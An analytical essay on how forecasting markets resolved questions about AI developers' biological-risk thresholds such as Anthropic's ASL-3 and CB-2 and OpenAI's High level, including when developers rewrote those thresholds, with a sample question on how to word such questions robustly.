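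Hedgehog applied the same ruling to Manifold's *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model*, which had six traders and asked how many arithmetic operations the model's training would take. Because the ruling counts Opus 4.5 rather than Opus 4 as the first ASL-3 model, Hedgehog is waiting for a credible report of the figure for Opus 4.5.

The correct answer to the fifth market, Manifold's *When will there first be a credible report that an AI system*, was the date of the first public report with credible evidence that a model was ASL-3, even if people only agreed later that the evidence should count. Two days after the announcement, its 12 traders put 76% on the second quarter of 2025. Its wording supports the May date better than the other four markets' wording does, because a report can contain credible evidence without reaching a firm conclusion.

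### Did OpenAI "report" that a model had "achieved" High?

Metaculus had a similar problem with OpenAI. In *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), Metaculus asked when the company would first report a system reaching the High and Critical levels in the biological and chemical category. The question opened on 1 July 2025, less than two weeks after Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to reach High soon. On 17 July, OpenAI announced that it was treating ChatGPT agent as High. A copy of the question saved that November still showed forecasts of 14 April 2026 for High and 16 August 2027 for Critical.

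"Report as having achieved" requires a determination that the model reached the threshold, while "treat as" does not, so the two wordings lead to different answers whenever a developer acts before it is sure. If a later laboratory study showed that ChatGPT agent could not help novices, a report that it had achieved High would have been wrong, but OpenAI would still have treated it as High.

The wording favours waiting for a firmer statement than the July one, because "achieved" more naturally describes the model than OpenAI's classification of it. But the classification determines what OpenAI must do before it can sell a model, so a resolver might reasonably count the July statement and say that a model has achieved a level once the company puts it there. The summary of the GPT-6 Astra system card would fit the wording better, since it says OpenAI "determined" that the model reaches High,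 although the card's biology section is still precautionary.

The April 2026 forecast was about nine months too late if the July 2025 statement counts, but nearly five months too early if the first statement to count was the GPT-6 Astra summary of September 2026.

The biology question had no comments and only one forecaster, who may not have returned after July, so the November copy is weak evidence that forecasters had adopted the strict reading. Metaculus had 45 forecasters on the matching question about AI self-improvement. With so little attention on the biology question, nobody was likely to point out the developer's caveat to the resolver, as theincredibleholk had done on Manifold.

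*AI and Biological Risk* also quotes a forecast on whether OpenAI would report a model as High or higher on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by the end of 2025. The forecast stood at 65% weeks or months after OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High. A forecaster who was sure that "treat as" counted as reporting should have given a probability close to 100%.

The table gives the reading that each question's wording best supports.

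| Question | Traders or forecasters | Does the 2025 announcement satisfy the wording? | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz: a "dangerously ASL-3" model | 60 | Not by the definition, but the author's judgment decides | YES, 23 May 2025 |
| cash: an announcement "without hedging" | 36 | No | 37%, late 2025 |
| Hedgehog: when a system first qualifies | 12 | Doubtful, because Anthropic had not said that Opus 4 qualified | "Other", 24 November 2025 |
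| Hedgehog: misuse or autonomy | 21 | No | Author planned to resolve on Opus 4.5 |
| Hedgehog: when Anthropic first trains one | 13 | No | In May 2025, author planned a poll on Opus 4 |
| Hedgehog: first credible report | 12 | Probably, if the evidence was credible | 76% on the second quarter of 2025 |
| Hedgehog: training computation | 6 | Depends on which model counts as first | Waiting for a figure on Opus 4.5 |
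| Metaculus: OpenAI reports High | 1 | No, if "achieved" describes the model | Forecast of April 2026, stored November 2025 |

### What a ruling costs a forecaster

Suppose someone had forecast 89% on cash's question, its price in July. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the possible results are:

- YES: (0.89 − 1)² = 0.0121
- NO: (0.89 − 0)² = 0.7921
- Annulment: no score

The score for NO is about 65 times the score for YES. All three results were possible without new evidence about biology, because cash could have relented, kept waiting until the deadline, or decided that the question had no fair answer.

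A forecaster on such a question has to estimate two things. Let *d* be the chance that Anthropic makes a firm determination before the deadline, and *r* the chance that the resolver answers YES without one. Then:

P(YES) = *d* + (1 − *d*) · *r*

If traders thought cash had a 30% chance of accepting the precaution, a price of 89% implies they put the chance of a firm determination at about 84%. If they thought cash had an 80% chance of accepting it, the same price implies only 45%. These are very different forecasts of what Anthropic would do, but nobody could tell from the price alone which one traders held.

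A forecaster who foresaw exactly what Anthropic would do in May 2025, and assumed that it would count as ASL-3, might have given 89% to both Mowshowitz's question and cash's. If cash's question resolved NO, the forecaster's average Brier score on the pair would be 0.4021, which is worse than the 0.25 scored by someone who knew nothing and answered 50% to both.

These markets were small and used play money, so their prices are weak evidence of what informed people believed. One determined trader can move a market with a dozen participants. Prices differed widely even between two of Hedgehog's own markets that by then both depended on when Opus 4 had finished training. "Other" stood at 98% in the market on when a system would first qualify, but at some point after 25 May it was only 16% in the market on when Anthropic would train one.

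But more money doesn't remove the problem. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes traders who bet on whether Polymarket would launch its US platform before the end of the year. In November the company opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed over whether it had gone "live". The outcome went to a blockchain vote. Limited launches and provisional activations are both hard to resolve because the company has done only part of what the question describes.

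*Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, attributes such disputes to the number of markets. Thousands resolve every month, so a few will depend on an odd case that the small print didn't cover, such as a national leader missing a key meeting because he is stuck in an elevator. The ASL-3 dispute was easier to foresee. Anthropic's policy had provided for precautionary treatment since October 2024, so a provisional activation was one of the most likely ways for the standard to come into use.

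Some later questions allow for this. FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, from November 2026, resolves YES if Anthropic either states that a model has crossed a next-tier threshold or activates the equivalent safeguards by the deadline, so a repeat of May 2025 at the higher level would count. The eligible thresholds include cybersecurity and automated AI research as well as biology. The statement must be about a model, so FutureSearch does not count a stock-market filing in which Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold without naming a model.

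## When a developer rewrites or drops the category a question depends on

Traders on the ASL-3 markets disagreed about one announcement, but Anthropic was still using the term the questions relied on. A question is harder to resolve if the developer redefines the term, or stops using it, while the question is open. OpenAI did this in April 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026. Both changes affected questions about biological weapons that people had already forecast.

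### OpenAI's new framework and the AI Digest survey

In the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, the website AI Digest and the research group AI Futures Project asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people responded. One question was whether OpenAI would report, by 31 December 2025, an AI system with "a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). A pre-mitigation score rates a model before the developer adds safeguards. The median forecast was a 30% chance.

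The question relied on OpenAI's original 2023 framework, which had four risk categories (CBRN, cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy) and four levels, from Low to Critical. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced it with a framework that has only the High and Critical levels and tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

The meaning of High changed too. Under the old framework, a model reached High on CBRN if it could enable an expert to develop a "novel threat vector" or help anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a CBRN threat. The new High covers only help to novices, and only with biological and chemical threats. Helping experts develop highly dangerous new threats now falls under Critical.

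In May, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explained how OpenAI's switch to a new framework affected the survey. The questions on cybersecurity and model autonomy had already resolved YES, because OpenAI had rated a model Medium in each category before the switch. If those models had come out a few months later, there would have been no Medium rating. The organisers expected the other two questions, on persuasion and CBRN, to "resolve AMBIGUOUS", because OpenAI's framework no longer tracked persuasion and tracked CBRN differently.

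The final results listed persuasion as N/A but CBRN as YES. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, published them after the end of the year. Its article doesn't explain why the organisers changed their minds about CBRN. It says only that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar" and refers readers to the survey page for the reasoning. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that Eli Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he made the resolution decisions and chose the scoring method.

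There is a good argument for YES. A model that helps novices create a known biological threat would almost certainly also have met the second part of the old definition. OpenAI had made High harder to reach, since a model that helped only experts, or only with radiological weapons, could have been High under the old framework but not the new one. A High rating under the new definition is therefore good evidence that the model would have been High under the old one.

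The argument against YES is that the question was about what OpenAI would *report*. After April 2025 OpenAI no longer gave models a CBRN score, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. Epoch AI's remark about GPT-5.2 is about what the model can do, not what OpenAI reported.

The argument for YES also has an awkward consequence. If OpenAI had rated no model High by December, the organisers could not fairly have answered NO, because a model might still have met the broader definition that OpenAI no longer used. The question could then only resolve YES or be annulled. Since an annulled question isn't scored, the best forecast is the chance of YES among the outcomes that count:

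Best forecast = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

Suppose a forecaster in May 2025 gave a 50% chance that OpenAI would declare a model High by December, and expected an annulment otherwise. The formula gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0), or 100%. The survey had closed by then, so no respondent could take advantage of this, but the change of ruling still affected their scores. The median forecast of 30% gets a Brier score of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the question resolves YES (lower is better), whereas an annulment would have left it unscored.

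The organisers' accounts also differ on the starting level for CBRN. Binksmith and colleagues put o1-preview, OpenAI's leading model when the survey opened, at Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity. Epoch AI correctly reports the reverse, as OpenAI's system card for the model shows. The survey's cybersecurity question also suggests that cybersecurity started at Low, since it asked whether a model would reach Medium. If respondents saw the mistaken ratings when they forecast, they would have thought CBRN had to rise two levels instead of one.

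Many respondents argued that models would struggle to develop truly novel threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but underestimated how much models could help non-experts. OpenAI's rewrite then made the respondents' best argument irrelevant, because the High category no longer involved novel threats.

AI Digest also offered its survey questions on Manifold and Metaculus, so more than one person might have to rule on the same wording. Manifold's copy of the question on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, names AI Digest as its resolution source, so traders there had to accept the organisers' decision. On Metaculus, the site's own administrators decide. Metaculus' version of the CBRN question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), was due to resolve on 1 January 2026. An early copy shows a forecast of 27% from six forecasters. In July 2025, two months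 after the organisers had said they would annul the original question, the forecast was 40% from nine forecasters. Metaculus resolved its cybersecurity and model autonomy questions YES, but no available copy shows what it did with the CBRN question.

### How Anthropic's biological thresholds changed

Anthropic added the CBRN-4 threshold in version 2.1 of its policy, on 31 March 2025. The threshold covered substantial help to state weapons programmes, and people soon wrote forecasting questions about when a model would reach it. Version 2.2, released that May, changed a security requirement but none of the biological thresholds.

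Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0 of 24 February 2026. Earlier versions set out specific controls for each AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid" for future models, and the policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. Anthropic still uses the levels to refer to protections already in place. ASL-3 therefore remains in use, but Anthropic no longer plans future safeguards around an ASL-4.

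In the same rewrite, Anthropic replaced its CBRN thresholds with one for known chemical and biological weapons and one for novel ones. These correspond to CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. Anthropic reworded the novel-weapons threshold three months later, in version 3.3. The table compares all five wordings.

| Threshold | In force | Who gets the help | What the model must be able to do | Weapons covered |
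|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Until 24 February 2026 | People with a basic technical background | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Known weapons | From 24 February 2026 | People with a basic technical background | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Chemical and biological, with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
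| CBRN-4 | 31 March 2025 to 24 February 2026 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Novel weapons, first wording | 24 February to 26 May 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Chemical and biological, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
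| Novel weapons, second wording | From 26 May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Stand in for a world-leading specialist from design to deployment | Chemical and biological, with potential consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

For known weapons, Anthropic's new threshold is narrower than CBRN-3, which it replaced. A model that helped someone build a radiological device, or a chemical weapon too small to cause a catastrophe, could have met CBRN-3 but would not meet the new threshold. Any model that meets the new threshold would also have met CBRN-3, so a question about CBRN-3 could still resolve YES if Anthropic determined that a model met the new one.

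For novel weapons, however, a model could meet either the February or the May wording without meeting the other. A model that significantly helped an expert team with one difficult stage of the work but could not replace a leading specialist might meet the February wording but not the May one. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, would meet the May wording but not the February one. CBRN-4 had no minimum level of damage. A model could have met it by greatly speeding up a state's existing chemical weapons programme, without meeting either later wording.

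This difference may already have affected one of Anthropic's decisions. In June 2026, weeks after the second wording took effect, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, although it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. That comes close to the help described in the February wording. If the help extended to weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, Mythos 5 would have crossed the threshold in force a month earlier.

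Anthropic says it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". The timing doesn't show any other motive, and the company lowered the required level of damage in the same edit, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But a forecaster who correctly predicted in March what Anthropic's summer model could do might still have been wrong about the declaration.

### Questions left open on CBRN-4 and ASL-4

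Several long-running questions use the old terms. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) asks about "CBRN risk level 4". It opened in June 2025 and closes in January 2036. In November 2025, its three forecasters put the date at October 2027. Anthropic dropped the category eight months after the question opened.

Metaculus could annul the question under its rules for questions whose underlying assumptions have failed. It could instead accept the novel-weapons threshold as a successor, but it would then have to explain why a threshold with different weapons, different users and a minimum level of damage counts as the same thing. Or it could wait until 2036 and record that Anthropic never made the report. That would follow the question's wording most closely, but it would also be the most misleading option, because readers might conclude that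 no model had become that dangerous.

The forecasters could have allowed for some of the risk that Anthropic would rewrite the threshold. If Anthropic had only a 20% chance each year of rewriting a given threshold, CBRN-4 would have had about a 60% chance (0.8^2.3) of lasting until October 2027 and about a 10% chance of lasting until the question closed. Anthropic changed its thresholds faster than that. CBRN-4 lasted less than 11 months, and the first wording of its replacement lasted three months.

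Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* has a similar problem. It relies on reports by Anthropic and quotes the definitions of CBRN-4 and two thresholds for automated AI research. It attributes them to the October 2024 policy, although CBRN-4 dates from March 2025, according to Anthropic's log. In December 2025, the market gave a 63% chance that Anthropic would reach ASL-4 before the second half of 2030. It also gave 50% for a deadline in early 2028 and 48% for one six months later, even though a later deadline can't be less likely to be met. The market had only five traders, and none of them had corrected this. Since February 2026, a literal YES has been unlikely because Anthropic would have to bring back a label it has stopped using for future safeguards.

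Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* had the opposite problem, because it used the policy of September 2023, in which Anthropic described ASL-4 as "not yet defined". The market could still have resolved, because it required only that Anthropic assert the label "without hedging" by the end of 2025. But readers would have learned very little about a model's abilities from a YES unless they also checked what Anthropic meant by ASL-4 on that day.

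Some question writers have tried to apply an old question to a new policy, as Hedgehog did in May 2025 for a Manifold market on whether misuse or autonomy would bring the first ASL-3 model. Anthropic had reorganised its policy since the market opened, but Hedgehog thought the evaluations were "more or less" the same. Before Anthropic activated ASL-3, Hedgehog told traders which of the current thresholds would count. The market would also resolve N/A after six months if Anthropic adopted a policy against disclosing the information.

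FutureSearch's question avoids the old labels by asking about an "ASL-4-equivalent" determination before 21 May 2027. Either a declaration or new safeguards would count. FutureSearch puts the probability at 78%, mainly because it expects Anthropic to activate new safeguards for automated AI research. Anthropic has published a target of 1 January 2027 for comprehensive monitoring of its AI development, and its next Risk Report is due around February.

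FutureSearch considers a CB-2 declaration a less likely route because Claude Mythos 5.2 still makes persistent errors of scientific judgment. FutureSearch's question accepts several thresholds, so it can probably still be resolved if the categories are rewritten again. But most of the 78% now comes from thresholds unrelated to biology, and readers cannot work out the forecast for biological weapons from the total.

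The resolver also has to decide what counts as "equivalent." For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. If it extended its existing classifiers to a few more kinds of request, one resolver might count that as next-tier safeguards and another as a routine update. FutureSearch itself thinks Anthropic might describe new measures as policy updates or rename its tiers again.

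### A threshold met with no model named

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public files a registration statement called an S-1. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic disclosed in an amended S-1 of 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research and development. It based this on expected progress and the overall pace of acceleration, not on what its current models had been observed to do. The determination was about the company and named no model, and Anthropic's recent system cards still placed its current models below the threshold.

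These statements can both be true because of how Anthropic had rewritten the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic would have had to determine that one model could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. By July, the threshold would be met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also be met if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the doubling and further acceleration likely.

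In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, so models gain by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the rate would bring two years' progress, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. A company could expect such a doubling without being able to identify the model responsible, or before that model existed.

The filing would resolve similar-looking questions differently. "Will Anthropic announce that it has met its AI research threshold?" should resolve YES. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached or* (2025), which asks about levels 4 and 5 of the older research thresholds, should not resolve on the filing alone. Anthropic did not report that any "AI system" had reached a threshold, and it had retired both levels.

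Anthropic's rule on outside reviews of its Risk Reports has the same difficulty. One condition for a required review is that the report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold. It is unclear whether the rule applies when the company has met the threshold but no particular model has.

Anthropic would find it harder to make such a statement about biology, because its thresholds for weapons describe what AI systems can do and don't mention expectations. It might still write that "our models" meet CB-2, since it expects to analyse similar models together in its Risk Reports. A question about whether a *named* model had reached CB-2 could then be hard to resolve, even after a clear declaration.

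### Why developers revise their thresholds, and what forecasters lose

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI formally tracks only risks it considers plausible, measurable, severe, newly created by AI, and either immediate or irreversible. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research. It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its tools in political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. It may be reasonable not to rate all of these on one scale, but the change left the survey's organisers with no rating for persuasion, regardless of what OpenAI's models could do.

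Anthropic's main reason for its 2026 rewrite was that overall risk depends on several developers. If one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI notes that this turned some demanding safeguards, such as a high standard of security against theft, into industry-wide recommendations, but that Anthropic did not lower any protections it already had.

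That argument explains why Anthropic dropped some of its promises, but not why it redefined the abilities that make a model dangerous, since those don't depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's better argument for changing the thresholds is that its earlier wording didn't describe the danger well. The May 2026 text supports this by specifying that a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, that there might be hundreds of the relevant specialists in the world, and that the comparison is with the best AI models of 2023. The February text said only "significantly help", so an outside expert would have a better chance of applying the new version consistently.

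Anthropic has found its research threshold even harder to define. In April 2026 it clarified that "doubling" referred to the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if progress was much faster than it would have been without AI tools but the overall rate was constant or slowing. Readers had raised real ambiguities, and forecasters would rather have them settled before a declaration than after. But people who had already made forecasts based on the earlier wording could not have known how Anthropic would settle them.

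After such a change, ratings from different years no longer measure the same thing. In May 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 was not near ASL-4, and in June 2026 it was much less sure that Mythos 5 was below CB-2. Models improved a great deal in that time, but Anthropic also changed the threshold twice, so the two judgments don't show how much of the gap had closed. Comparisons between companies also become outdated. *AI and Biological Risk* compared OpenAI's High and Critical levels with Anthropic's CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 thresholds and found the frameworks only slightly different, but Anthropic has since replaced both.

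Statistics offices face the same problem when they change how they measure unemployment or prices. They often publish the old and new series side by side for a while, so users can see how much of a change in the figures comes from the new method. An AI developer could do the same by rating its next few models against both the old and new thresholds. Anthropic keeps a dated log of its revisions, and its policy page lists marked-up copies for versions 3.1 to 3.3. It lists none for version 3.0, which changed so much that a resolver has to compare it with the previous version by hand.

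Some question writers now plan for revisions. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* copies a question about an OpenAI test of AI research ability from AI Digest's 2026 survey. If OpenAI changes the set of tasks, the market uses the latest official version. If OpenAI publishes no results in 2026, the market resolves as ambiguous. Traders still have to guess how hard any new tasks would be, because harder tasks could lower the reported score even if the models had improved.

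## Writing a question that survives contact with its source

A question writer has to make eight decisions before anyone forecasts, including how to handle a revised test. The disputes over ASL-3 arose because the writers hadn't decided whether a precaution counts. The CBRN-4 questions failed over another of these decisions, what to do when the developer rewrites the threshold.

### Eight choices

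The writer must first choose which of the five events counts: a test result, a threshold determination, precautionary treatment, activation of safeguards, or release. A test result is easy to check and can come from outside testers, but tests go out of date. A determination is closest to the ability people care about, but developers rarely make one. Activation has a clear date, but outsiders can't inspect the safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on OpenAI's July 2025 launch, points out that a claim that the High security controls are in place would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". A question on activation should therefore resolve on the developer's statement that the safeguards are on. Release is easy to verify but provides almost no evidence about biology.

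The second choice is whether wording such as "treats as" and "cannot rule out" counts. Counting it makes sense if the question is about what the company will do, but not if it is about what the model can do. If the platform allows it, the writer can ask both questions, changing only this clause. Suppose forecasters give 70% to the lenient version, which either a precaution or a determination would satisfy, and 25% to the strict version, which requires a determination. The difference is their estimate that there is a 45% chance the developer will take precautions without making a determination by the deadline, which a single ASL-3 market could not provide.

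Next, the writer has to decide whether the question is about one model or the whole company. Naming a model in advance is risky. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card covers several models under one product name, and OpenAI treated one of them, gpt-5-thinking, as High, so a question about whether "GPT-5" was High would need a ruling on whether one component is enough. Writing "any model" avoids that problem. A question about the company as a whole would also count statements that name no model, like the one in Anthropic's share filing. For biology, it is better to require that an existing model have the ability.

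Internal models are harder for a question to cover. Under the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic had to include an internal model in its Risk Reports if it determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Version 3.4, from July, requires this only for risks from misaligned AI or automated research. Anthropic could therefore internally use a model that met its novel-weapons threshold without having to report on it, if the model was more dangerous than earlier ones only in biology. A question writer can still count statements about internal models toward resolution, but there will probably be few.

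The fifth choice is whether to tie the question to a fixed version of the safety framework or include a successor clause. A fixed version, such as version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy for a question written on 22 May 2025, gives forecasters a text that can't change. But developers stop judging models against a threshold once they retire it, so the question may then have no resolution source. A successor clause with a word such as "equivalent" allows the question to be resolved under a new threshold, but leaves the resolver to decide what is equivalent. A stricter clause accepts a new threshold only if every model that met it would also have met the old one, so that any YES would also have been a YES under the old wording.

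The simplest approach to silence is to resolve the question NO, as long as readers know that NO then means "no public statement". Forecasters may overestimate how often companies keep quiet. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, many respondents to the AI Digest survey thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The median forecast was 62%, and the top reported score was 82%. Redactions are easier to spot than silence, because Anthropic has committed to disclose each one in its Risk Reports and to try to give a brief reason. For reversals, the question writer can count the first statement or wait to see whether it lasts. Two weeks is long enough for the developer to correct a mistake, but the six months that Hedgehog allowed on Manifold gave Anthropic time to change its mind.

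Annulling a question when its threshold disappears distorts forecasts, even though it seems fair. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer will make a declaration within a year, and it is equally likely to come at any time in that year. There is also an independent 50% chance that the developer will rewrite the threshold halfway through the year, in which case the platform annuls the question unless it has already resolved YES.

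P(YES) = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.225

P(NO) = 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35

Best forecast = 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.35) ≈ 39%

If a rewrite would annul a question whose true chance is 30%, forecasters do best by answering 39%, because annulment removes many of the NOs and few of the YESes. Juan Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes an alternative: closing the question early and scoring it under the old criteria. The honest forecast is then 22.5%, the chance of a declaration before the rewrite or the deadline, whichever comes first. Annulment is safest when it depends only on facts already fixed when the question opened, such as a misquoted threshold.

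Finally, someone has to decide disputes. The question's author can do this quickly but may apply the same words differently in two markets. A vote looks more democratic, but the voters may hold shares in the outcome. Manifold's market on when a system would first qualify as ASL-3 provided for a one-week poll if traders disagreed about whether a source was credible. Platform staff or a named panel are better placed to decide, provided they have no forecast at stake.

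A writer can settle several smaller points in a sentence each:

- Does the deadline apply to the date on the document or to the day the public could first read it, and in which time zone?
- Do drafts and preliminary results count?
- If the summary and the detailed section of a system card disagree, which one prevails?
- If a document paraphrases the threshold, does the framework's own wording still apply?
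- If the question uses a test score, do refusals count as correct answers?
- If an agency changes its name, does its successor count?

It also helps to have other people look for gaps before the question opens. In 2021, Gil noted that Polymarket offered bounties of hundreds of dollars to anyone who found a flaw in its criteria. He also described Augur, a market where people could bet that a question would turn out to be invalid. A high price on that bet was a sign not to spend much time on the question.

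### Four ways to depend less on one company

**Requiring several developers.** A question writer could require both Anthropic and OpenAI to declare that one of their models has reached the company's own threshold before the question resolves YES. Suppose each company has an 80% chance of declaring if its model has reached the threshold and a 30% chance if it hasn't. If the companies decide independently, requiring both declarations lowers the chance of a YES from 30% to 9% when neither model has reached its threshold, but also from 80% to 64% when both have.

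The two companies' decisions aren't independent, because they read each other's system cards, use some of the same outside testers and face similar pressures. The second declaration also doesn't confirm the first, because it concerns a different model and a different threshold. A question that requires both declarations can't resolve YES until the more reticent company makes one. In 2025 the two companies took precautions eight weeks apart, so a question that counted precautionary declarations would have resolved YES on 17 July. One that required firm findings would still have been in doubt in September 2026, when Anthropic judged that a model had CB-1 capabilities but OpenAI used both firm and precautionary wording in the same card.

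Requiring confirmation from both the developer and a government body adds a source that doesn't sell models, but no agency appears to have said publicly whether a named model has reached a biological threshold. Any question that required this would have resolved NO so far, whatever the models could do. The contract on North Korea's missile launch failed in the same way when the US Department of Defense declined to confirm the launch. A government body is more useful for a narrower fact that it already measures, such as how long its experts need to get past a model's safeguards. The developer's statement and the agency's measurement can then settle separate questions.

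A question can name an independent panel to decide how it resolves. Some people who write AI questions have proposed a "resolution council", a standing group of volunteer AI researchers who would rule on questions that no published fact can settle, including hypothetical ones. For example, AI researchers may be able to build a program that teaches itself to play Othello at a superhuman level, even if nobody has built one. A question about whether such a program exists would resolve NO, but the council could rule on whether it was possible. It could similarly judge whether a model meets a retired threshold.

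Forecasters have tried smaller versions of this. A Metaculus contest included a question on whether Democrats would win a majority in the US Senate, defined as 51 seats or more. They won 50 and controlled the chamber through the vice president's vote. The contest's rules called for contested cases to be judged by at least three independent people who didn't know the organisers' hypotheses or who was taking part. The question still resolved according to the literal definition. A bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell cultured meat by the end of 2021 also went to an arbiter, who, according to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, was not certain afterwards that the decision was right.

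A panel takes up experts' time and is hard to staff. Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers could serve as a model. They require experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and exclude teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. But many of the people who know the biology best already test models for the developers. If a panel asks for unpublished results, its members may have to sign confidentiality agreements, and forecasters won't be able to check their reasoning.

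**Scoring forecasters against each other.** This method needs no resolution source. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing forecasters with strong track records into two independent groups. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group and does better the closer they get:

Error = (own forecast − other group's median)²

A platform could ask directly whether a given model would enable a novice to make a known biological weapon, and score the answers within days by how closely they match another group's median. If everyone expects the other group to aim for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, meaning one that people converge on without communicating.

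People can also converge on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling, and nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. The group reaches the careful answer only if the others know that at least one forecaster will always do the modelling.

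In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten short-term quantities such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people rewarded by Brier score, −0.52 for people rewarded by reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for a control group with no reward for accuracy. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61), and the difference was statistically significant.

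That is encouraging, but the trial did not test the whole method. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants were predicting a separately recruited panel of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records, so the trial was closer to scoring against a trusted proxy. The topics also had plenty of public data, which biological capability lacks, and reciprocal scoring discourages people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the team will miss it only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of the time. For a confidential test result, each person's chance might be 1%. The team would then miss it about 60% of the time, so someone who knew the result would often score better by ignoring it.

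The two groups may also make the same mistake. Epoch AI cites research in which superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated uplift. Two panels of such people could have closely matched each other and scored well while both being wrong.

A forecasting tournament on existential risk used a related measure, asking people to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters best at this put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while those worst at it put the chance at 7%. Among the experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. People who predict others well may understand the opposing arguments better, but this doesn't show that their own forecasts are more accurate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends such measures as a supplement to ordinary scoring. These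 measures would also work best in biology alongside questions that resolve.

### A model question on a developer's declaration

*Will Anthropic state by 31 December 2027 that one of its models has reached its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2)?*

1. Event: The question resolves YES if Anthropic publishes a statement between 1 January and 31 December 2027 (UTC) that a model has reached the threshold. "Has", "meets", "crosses", "we judge" and "we determine" all count, even if Anthropic adds that it is uncertain.
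2. Precaution: It is not enough for Anthropic to treat a model as having reached the threshold, to state that it cannot rule this out, or to activate safeguards.
3. Models: The statement may concern any existing Anthropic model or group of models, named or unnamed, released or internal. Statements about expected progress do not count.
4. Threshold: The wording is that of version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, copied in full below the question. It overrides any paraphrase. A replacement threshold counts if every model that met it would also meet the version 3.4 wording. If Anthropic drops the threshold or adopts a replacement that fails this test, the question closes the day before the change takes effect and resolves on what Anthropic had published by then.
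5. Source: Anthropic's system cards, Risk Reports, website and regulatory filings count. If two passages conflict, the more detailed discussion of chemical and biological risk prevails. News reports do not count.
6. Silence: If Anthropic has published no qualifying statement by the deadline, the question resolves NO. Redacted passages count as silence.
7. Reversal: The resolver waits 14 days after a qualifying statement. If Anthropic corrects the statement in that time, the corrected version counts. Later changes do not.
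8. Annulment: The platform annuls the question only if Anthropic had published a qualifying statement before 1 January 2027, or if the copied wording was not in force on that date.
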